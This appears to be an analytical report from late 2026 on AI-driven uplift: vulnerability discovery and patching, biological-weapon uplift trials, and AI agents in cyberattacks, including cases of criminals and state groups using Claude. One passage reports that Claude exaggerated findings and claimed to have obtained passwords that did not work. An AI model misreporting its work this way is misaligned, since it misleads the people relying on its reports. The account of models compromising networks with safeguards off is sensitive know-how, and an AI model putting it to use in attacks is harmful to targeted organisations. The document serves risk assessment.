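*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws publicly recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 (KIberblick, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, which tracks software flaws, attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searching. Some of the rise comes from record-keeping, however. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that organisations had expanded their cataloguing and added old flaws. Forecasters cited in that article expected the number of flaws needing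 urgent attention to stay flat, but the total number of flaws has already far exceeded their forecast.

Not every recorded flaw is used in an attack. VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks on a number of flaws equal to about 1.4% of those recorded, both in the first half of the year and by mid-November. If that share stays the same while the number of recorded flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles.

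The actual count of exploited flaws has not doubled, because the share of flaws exploited was higher in 2025. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones that year, about 1.8% of the flaws recorded. According to KIberblick, VulnCheck had counted 1,363 for 2026 by 13 November. That is 54% more than in all of 2025.

Much of the increase seems to have come since June. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck (2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first six months of the year, only 10% more than in the previous six, while recorded flaws rose 45%. He concluded in July that people had overhyped AI's effect. If the November total uses the same method, about 870 more followed in the next four and a half months, and the monthly rate more than doubled. Garrity's conclusion now looks premature, though some of these flaws may be old ones that VulnCheck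 only recently learned of.

The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit is a poor measure of risk. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not calculate it, since the number of recorded flaws is growing partly because more organisations can now issue records. Attackers may also take months or years to use a flaw, so the share for recent flaws will probably rise. A count of exploited flaws does not measure attack volumes either, since one flaw can affect a single company or a million.

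Flaws found with AI don't seem especially attractive to attackers. Garrity identified 1,061 of them and found evidence of attacks on 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. We would expect this if AI mostly adds to the number of known flaws without changing which ones are worth exploiting.

### From finding to fixing

Defenders benefit from the flaws AI finds only when someone fixes them. Large software companies have fixed many. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July release, a record at the time, and Mozilla used AI to find and fix hundreds in its products within a single release cycle, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).

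Open-source projects are further behind. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that by early September the company counted 26,153 findings in total but had entered only 2,736 in the ledger. Anthropic marked 2,096 as reported to maintainers and 202 as fixed. By early November there were 37,966 findings and 217 fixes (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026), an increase of nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in about two months.

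These figures probably make Glasswing look worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger leaves out flaws partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own software and quietly repair. Most of the findings had also not yet reached a maintainer in September, so the lack of fixes for them is weak evidence of how fast maintainers work. But even among the flaws Anthropic had reported, only a small minority had been fixed.

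Much of the time spent fixing vulnerabilities goes to checking reports. Stenberg says that each report to curl takes hours or days to assess, but that a confirmed problem is usually quick to fix. The reports rarely include a fix, and many describe ordinary bugs that don't affect security. VulnCheck says that curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner.

Companies can do more of this work before they contact a project. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

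In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, D should therefore be the number of flaws the defender has fixed, not the number found. If both sides find eight flaws out of ten but the defender has repaired only two, the attacker can expect to have 6.4 usable flaws, compared with 1.6 if the defender had repaired all eight. Better AI search can help attackers even when defenders use the same tool just as much, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a maintainer.

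### Who installs the patch

Attackers can also compare a program before and after an update to find the flaw it fixed, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The researchers attributed the rise to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into attacks, rather than to a large number of zero-days, and thought criminals might be using AI to analyse patches.

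When attackers learn of a flaw from its patch, publishing the patch reduces expected exposure only if the share of organisations that never install it is smaller than the chance that attackers would have found the flaw on their own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw affects 10,000 organisations and 10% never install the patch. Publishing it leaves 1,000 exposed. If attackers have a 2% chance of finding the flaw on their own, the expected number exposed without a patch is 200, so publishing increases exposure fivefold. If AI raises that chance to 30%, the expected number without a patch is 3,000, and publishing cuts exposure by two-thirds.

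Organisations also have less time to patch. Garrity found that, for exploited flaws, the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Attacks can come much sooner when someone publishes working exploit code. KIberblick reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, found that 88% of attacks with such code available began within 48 hours of its release. In the most urgent cases, the US cybersecurity agency CISA now requires federal agencies to patch within three days.

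Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, but a small clinic or town water company may have nobody whose main job is security. Even at the largest organisations, a hurried update can break something else. Hendrix and Faler link the rush to patch with outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, among others.

Some equipment can't be patched because its manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. The owner has to replace it or disconnect it, which is expensive if it controls a pump or a scanner that still works. CISA issued a separate directive in 2026 about unsupported devices at the edge of a network, such as old routers and firewalls. Attackers heavily target edge devices, both old and new. They also target website software, which accounted for a third of the newly exploited flaws in Garrity's count. Many of those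 flaws were in add-ons for WordPress, which plenty of small businesses use without security staff.

Defenders as a group could therefore gain from AI while the least protected organisations lose. When estimating the risk of severe incidents, average security matters less than which organisations fall behind. If most companies patch faster but hospitals and water systems don't, the number of successful attacks could fall while the chance of a deadly one rises.

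### Why biology is different

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, and their reasoning about software doesn't carry over easily. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of computers overnight. A vaccine against a new pathogen must be developed, tested in trials, manufactured and then given to people one at a time. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast, and much of the world waited longer. Moderna designed its vaccine within days, so faster design by AI would have saved very little of that time.

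Defenders would also struggle to reach saturation. They can't prepare a vaccine for every pathogen that someone might modify or create, and a vaccine may protect only some of the people who receive it. Better ventilation, protective equipment and early detection work against many pathogens at once, but they have to be physically supplied and installed. Deaths from a biological attack also can't be reversed, whereas a company can often restore its files from a backup after a cyberattack.

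For these reasons, the most useful defences against biological attack act before anyone releases a pathogen. Rescorla expects defences against AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to be largely physical, including restrictions on ingredients, checks on orders for dangerous agents, and police and intelligence work. These measures can work however the attacker learned the method, but they work better against some weapons than others. Nuclear material is very hard to get, while many starting materials for chemical and biological weapons are readily available, according to Rescorla.

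## Does lack of skill hold back attacks with biological and other mass-casualty weapons?

Where the materials for a weapon are easy to get, people feel safe in large part because they believe few others know how to use them. General-purpose AI weakens this reason for feeling safe only if lack of skill is what stops attackers now and a model can supply that skill.

Researchers can't ethically test a real attack from start to finish, so they give people part of the task, or a harmless imitation of it, and compare those with AI to those without. AI has helped most with problems people solve at a computer. Any benefit in the laboratory has been too small for the trials so far to measure reliably.

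### Written attack plans

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports the best-known early trial, which used models from the summer of 2023. Fifteen teams at RAND played attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist group. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to plan a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and 11 also had one of two language models.

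Eight specialists in biology or security scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, which gives a plan with uneven scores a lower result than an ordinary average would. For example, scores of 9 and 1 combine to 3 instead of 5. Plans written with a model did not score significantly higher or lower than the others.

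That result is mostly of historical interest now because the models are so old. The trial was also a weak test at the time, because only four teams worked without AI. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between the teams' members probably mattered much more than access to a model. Most teams were meant to include someone with biology experience, so the trial didn't show what a novice could do. Walsh (2024) warned against treating it, or a similar study by OpenAI, as conclusive.

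Anthropic got a different result with newer models. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic reported that people who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group and that their plans had far fewer critical failures.

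A score 2.53 times as high doesn't mean an attack would be 2.53 times as likely to work, because graders give partial credit. A plan that gets eight of ten steps right still fails if either of the other two is essential. Anthropic calls these trials imperfect proxies because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and an attacker's persistence. It has since tested trained biologists as well. In 2026, those who used its Mythos Preview model averaged 4.3 critical failures per plan, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Opus 4.6, and the graders judged no plan fully workable.

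Amazon ran a much larger planning trial, the only one here to cover all four kinds of mass-casualty weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) collected plans from 527 "red teams" (participants who play attackers) to test a model that was not yet public. For most weapons, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have finished a degree in it. In most scenarios, a lone attacker with $7,500 wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. In the nuclear scenario, a smuggler with $75,000 tried to acquire and move nuclear material.

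One group of participants had the model from the start, a second never had it, and a third wrote a plan without it on one day and revised the plan with it on another. The researchers could therefore test whether the model helped people write a plan from nothing and whether it helped them improve one they already had. They called uplift "material" only if a measure of plan quality rose in both comparisons, by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale. The 67 experts who graded the plans didn't know which participants had used the model.

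| Weapon | Material uplift | Plans for which experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 11% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 21% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | Not assessed |

The last two columns are experts' estimates for plans written or revised with the model. Only radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, met the threshold for material uplift. Amazon then added training and filters to address this, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold when retested.

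In the chemical results, experts thought the model taught at an expert level in 69% of cases, yet the plans of people who used it weren't materially better than those of people with a search engine. A test of how well a model explains things can therefore be a poor guide to how much it helps.

"No" in the table means that the model missed a demanding threshold, not that it gave no help. The operational side of the chemical plans, for example, improved when people revised them with the model on a second day. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day. Nobody carried out any of the plans either, so the percentages are informed guesses.

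### Biology problems on a computer

A written plan can sound convincing but be wrong. Problems with known answers avoid this risk, and some are closer to the technical work an attack would need. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and typically did one programming task each.

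The researchers describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' ratios of correct to wrong answers. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. This is still a large improvement, though novices with AI got most of the answers wrong.

On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while expert virologists scored 22% without it. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these comparisons may overstate how well the novices did relative to them.

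The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices who could consult models scored 25%. Many of the novices would have done better by copying a model's answer. Trials with people can therefore understate how much a model could help someone who knew how to use it. Tests of the model alone, however, overstate how much it would help a typical novice.

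On one of the eight sets of problems, AI made no clear difference. People with AI scored 53%, and people without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect this removed the need to search for information, which was where AI would have helped. The evidence for this explanation is weak because they had also left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to help.

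Multiple-choice tests leave out practical problems such as sample contamination. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that such evaluations make AI-assisted bioweapons look plausible but are not strong evidence that amateurs could build them, partly because they miss the physical obstacles. Answering that objection requires trials in a real laboratory.

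### Novices in the laboratory

In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in which eight people carried out fairly basic procedures. Anthropic saw no uplift from AI, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so AI had little room to improve the results.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology. They had to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the ChatGPT group would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

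After a second attempt, four of the five people with ChatGPT had succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the other group, but the individual results add up to two. Staff helped people who got stuck, so the trial doesn't show what participants could have done alone.

The researchers' observations may be more useful than the trial's totals. While designing the trial, they tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features, and its instructions to volunteers often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The text-based version used in the final trial seemed to avoid this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

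By far the largest laboratory trial took place at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The tasks imitated the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

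Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions or teacher. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the models' usual safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The people judging the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

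The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

AI looked more useful on measures of partial progress. About 69% of the people with AI grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The group with AI was also ahead on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Some of these people might have finished if the trial had lasted longer than eight weeks, though nobody knows how many.

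### Why the result rules out so little

Because so few people finished, chance had a large influence on the main result. If three more people in the group with AI had succeeded, the count would have been seven to five in that group's favor, and the trial would have seemed to show a modest benefit.

Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting about 40% of people with AI and 19% of people without it to finish. Far fewer finished, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

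To get more out of the data, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range.

The interval includes both a ratio of 1, which would mean that AI has no effect, and a ratio of 2, which would mean that it doubles the chance of success, so the trial rules out neither. For a task that 20% of novices can do without AI, the best estimate with AI is 28%, but anything from 15% to 52% would be consistent with the data. Hong and colleagues put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is another reason for caution.

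The trial does make a very large effect unlikely. If the models had made novices five or ten times as likely to succeed at a typical task, the effect should have been obvious even in a trial of this size. But this conclusion applies only to people like the participants, using models from mid-2025.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the Active Site result is that the models gave good instructions but the novices couldn't carry them out. Some of what participants reported fits this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like. Heavier users of the models were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

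SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND checked this explanation by reading participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models had often given wrong advice. They looked closely at the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method before starting any manual work. A good model should help with that choice, since it requires no manual skill.

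In the group with AI, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, including wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 of the 60 whose approach could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

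Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 were following an approach that could not have worked however skilful they were. If all 60 had started with a workable approach and succeeded at the same 41% rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a workable approach may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

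Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, though not necessarily a lot, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed, and assembling DNA is only one part of the process.

### How hard laboratory skills are to learn

The wider dispute is about how much protection tacit knowledge gives. Jia, Bostock and Mak argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (October 2026) that the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a whole procedure and recognise common failures in weeks to months. In their estimate, only expert judgement, such as diagnosing an undocumented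 failure, takes years.

Jia and colleagues at SecureBio say that the simplest routes to biological misuse require only basic skills. If so, governments that count on attackers' inexperience are relying on a barrier that a motivated person could overcome in a few months. The researchers point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer living things.

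The Active Site trial gives them some support. More than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. But very few completed the whole sequence, even though they were given a laboratory and supplies. Students who earn a biology degree also have teachers, and they don't have to hide their work. Nobody can safely publish a demonstration that basic skills are enough to make a weapon, so outsiders must take this part of the argument largely on trust.

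People who think tacit knowledge is a serious barrier usually cite history. In the 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that even well-funded state weapons programmes with trained staff struggled to turn scientific knowledge into working weapons. Much of the know-how belonged to teams that had worked together for years and was hard to pass on in writing. On this view, a lone novice lacks colleagues as well as skill, and a chatbot can replace only some of what colleagues provide.

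### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example. It had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. In the early 1990s it tried several times to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but these attempts caused no known deaths. The anthrax came from a practically harmless strain that vets use as a vaccine. Mouton and colleagues blame the failure with botulinum toxin on a poor understanding of the bacterium that makes it.

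The cult had more success with chemical weapons. It made the nerve agent sarin, which killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and injured thousands.

Aum was rich and determined but failed with biology, so it is reasonable to think that a lone novice with a laptop would probably fail too. The case gives much less reassurance about organised groups. Some of the cult's mistakes look like ones a knowledgeable adviser would catch, and current models are good at troubleshooting questions. An AI adviser would have been more useful to Aum's scientists than to most people, because they already had laboratories, equipment and some training.

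Aum's case also shows that a barrier around one weapon can push attackers towards another. The cult had sarin to fall back on, and a group that finds biology too difficult today might also turn to chemicals or explosives. A trial that measures uplift for a single weapon can't show whether attackers would switch weapons.

Some biological attacks have required much less skill. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts how followers of the Rajneesh movement contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella in 1984. About 750 people fell ill, but nobody died.

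### Who misuses models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. All five involved working scientists. If AI mainly helped novices, one might expect the companies that run the models to have caught novices instead. Anthropic does not assert that any of these scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names and countries.

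Two of the cases involved research that could make viruses more dangerous. One was on chikungunya, which mosquitoes spread, and the other was on bird flu. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a full grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The remaining two scientists used Claude to study or redesign toxins, largely with medical aims. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator of the platform in the chikungunya case returned within days.

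The help these scientists received varied. Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher, whom its filters had confined to older, weaker models, got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The help with drafting the grant application was more substantial, but it saved a scientist some writing without necessarily making an experiment more likely to work. Anthropic wrote that it did not take the cases as evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

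The cases don't rule out attempts by novices. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel activity it had found, so the cases are not a representative sample. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search like that will mostly find scientists. A novice who openly asks for help with a known weapon is more likely to be blocked by a filter at the first question, and may leave too little activity for a case study.

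Intent is also harder to judge in scientists than in novices. The same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and the person doing it may not know which. Anthropic says the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

Many security specialists still expect the main danger to come from people with less training. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, questioned over 100 national security experts. About 70% thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years, and they saw lower barriers for less skilled actors as its chief threat. The five published cases don't support that view, but they are too few and too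 selective a sample to be strong evidence against it.

There are far fewer scientists than novices, but scientists already have laboratories, materials and hands-on experience, so they face few of the obstacles that stopped most people in the Active Site trial.

### What the trials leave unmeasured

These trials all measure how well people do once they have agreed to try. They don't measure how many people would attempt a real attack, and differences in that number can change the overall risk a thousandfold. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* notes that experts disagree especially about lone attackers. It combines test results with historical cases and expert judgement, because a capability test alone can't produce an estimate of risk.

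The laboratory trials also gave people equipment and supplies. Hong and colleagues deliberately left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and the planning trials covered these steps only on paper. An attacker who can't complete these steps gains nothing from better instructions, since one hard step limits the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, judged in September 2026 that physical obstacles, such as the need for laboratories, trained staff and specialised equipment, still matter but are weakening, partly because some suppliers don't screen their orders.

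The participants also didn't have to avoid getting caught. A real attacker has to buy materials, store them and keep neighbours from getting suspicious about the smell, perhaps for months. Eight weeks was too short for more than 90% of the Active Site participants, and a longer effort is easier to discover. Amazon's graders estimated the chance that security forces would intervene, but only from reading the plans. No laboratory trial has tested whether AI makes an attacker harder to catch.

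Some of the differences favour the attacker. Active Site participants worked four hours a day and could not study at home, message anyone for advice or continue after the eighth week. A committed attacker could do all three. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, since better tools built around the models could also give more help.

The models used in the Active Site trial are also out of date. Most of the trial took place before GPT-5 came out, and participants could use Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, AI companies had released better models, which they have since replaced. A laboratory trial takes months to organise, run and analyse, so its results will nearly always describe models that people have stopped using.

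A repeat trial with current models would show whether better advice helps more novices finish. It would also be worth including trained biologists, because all five of Anthropic's published cases involved scientists, while every laboratory trial described here used novices.

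## Did cyberattacks and fraud grow as they came to need less skill?

A hacker needs no laboratory or controlled materials and can usually try again after a failure. If AI supplies the missing skill, little else may stop someone who wants to break into a network, so lower barriers should increase cybercrime before they increase most other kinds of attack. Models can now do work that used to take a trained hacker, criminals are using them, and officials in several countries reported more attacks in autumn 2026. It is much less clear how much of the rise AI caused.

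### From chatbots to agents

RAND gave people and AI agents the same capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. People had eight hours, with the leading chatbots of August 2025 to help. The chatbots did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount, and even participants with some background in cybersecurity almost never solved the harder challenges.

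In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the challenges to Claude Code, an agent running Anthropic models that were publicly available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only when a process froze.

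Unlike the chatbots, the agent ran the commands and chose each next step itself. The retest also used newer models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from letting them act.

No novices took part in the retest. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these challenges, which seems fair given how little the researchers contributed. Real companies are harder targets because they may notice an intruder and respond, whereas nobody was defending the systems in the challenges.

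### The December 2026 network test

The UK's AI Security Institute built a much harder test, the Zero Energy range, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike the designers of earlier ranges, the institute did not plant a weak route for models to find.

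On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

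Only eight months earlier, the AI Security Institute had found that the best model it tested, Claude Mythos Preview, finished an easier range in three of ten attempts. The new cost of $168 is also well within the $1,000 budget of an amateur, one of RAND's five levels of attacker.

An amateur could not simply repeat the result, however. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the conditions:

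- The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team watched it or responded.
- A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. That gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

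The test therefore measures how well a model moves through a network more than how well it gets into one, and it doesn't measure whether the model can avoid a security team. The institute also regards the result as a minimum, because a model that passes might have passed a harder test too.

Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence about this network. If the runs were independent, the true success rate on it is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. But the runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 were on the same one.

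The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges, which Irregular calls "Elite".

Many criminals will use cheaper models with weaker safeguards. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on the institute's easier range. A standard run on that range, with a fixed limit on how much text the model processes, cost about $85 with an Anthropic model and $1.19 with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The cheaper run may also achieve less, so these prices aren't costs per break-in. If the same delay applied to Zero Energy, open-weight models would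 match the December result around mid-2027.

### What attackers have done with AI

Several published reports describe both the attacker and the work AI did. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) covers a criminal who stole data and demanded money to keep it private. In November, the company published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Amazon's threat intelligence team reported in February 2026 on a Russian-speaking criminal who broke into firewalls, the devices that control traffic into a network. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes several more recent cases, including a breach linked to the crime group ShinyHunters.

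| Case | The attacker's own ability | What AI supplied | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | One person, doing what would have taken a team | Carried out the operation from start to finish | At least 17 organisations in a month, with some demands above $500,000 |
| Espionage, September 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | 80–90% of the work, by Anthropic's estimate | About 30 targets, with some successful break-ins |
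| Firewalls, January–February 2026 | Limited technical skill | Attack plans, code and step-by-step help | More than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries |
| ShinyHunters breach, 2026 | Criminals linked to an established group | Nearly all the work | More than 2,100 access tokens from over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours |

The firewall case is the clearest example of AI making up for a lack of skill. Amazon found that the attacker got in through login pages that the owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords, not through any flaw in the firewalls. When the attacker met a better-defended network, they usually failed and moved on to an easier one. AI seems to have let the attacker target far more networks without adding much to their skill against well-defended ones. In the four-factor equation, that is mostly an increase in attempts.

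In the other cases, AI replaced labour at least as much as skill. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying of the extortion case that "a single individual can conduct" what might have required a team of sophisticated attackers. A state-sponsored group already has trained staff, but AI lets them pursue more targets. Replacing either labour or skill lowers barriers, but only replacing skill brings in people who previously couldn't attack at all.

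Anthropic's August report also describes someone selling ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, for $400 to $1,200 a package. Anthropic thought the seller depended on Claude for the difficult parts of the code. Buyers need even less skill than the seller, though people were selling ready-made ransomware long before chatbots.

The newer cases involve harder work. Two Chinese undergraduates ran Claude around the clock to search for software flaws, and one of their projects produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In a campaign aligned with Russian state interests, attackers hit more than 20 government and defence organisations and stole over 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. Anthropic concluded that investigators can no longer infer who is behind an attack from its sophistication. Otto quotes the company's view that a hacktivist,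 criminals and a state spy had each run campaigns that "would have required many skilled operators" a year earlier.

Some security specialists doubted Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, questioned why attackers would get such obedient and competent work from models that often refuse or disappoint other users. Anthropic itself wrote that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its findings and claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

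The 80–90% figure is the share of the work that AI did, not how much AI increased the chance of success. If people still made the most important decisions, the remaining 10–20% could have limited what the attackers achieved. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) notes that only some of the attempted intrusions succeeded. Tentler's doubt was more reasonable in 2025 than it is now, because models have since broken into a hardened network without human help.

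### The rise in autumn 2026

Companies choose which cases to publish because they are notable, so those cases can't show whether attacks became more common. The best evidence of the overall trend comes from agencies that collect reports from many victims.

In November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had been attacked with "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs direct AI agents through an attack, and security professionals originally designed them to test their clients' defences. The most prominent is Artex, which attackers reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to the wide availability of these frameworks, together with cheap open models and resellers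 who illegally provide access to closed ones.

The NCSC gave no figures, so the "marked rise" it warned of could have been 20% or tenfold. It said some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold in the network for later use (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

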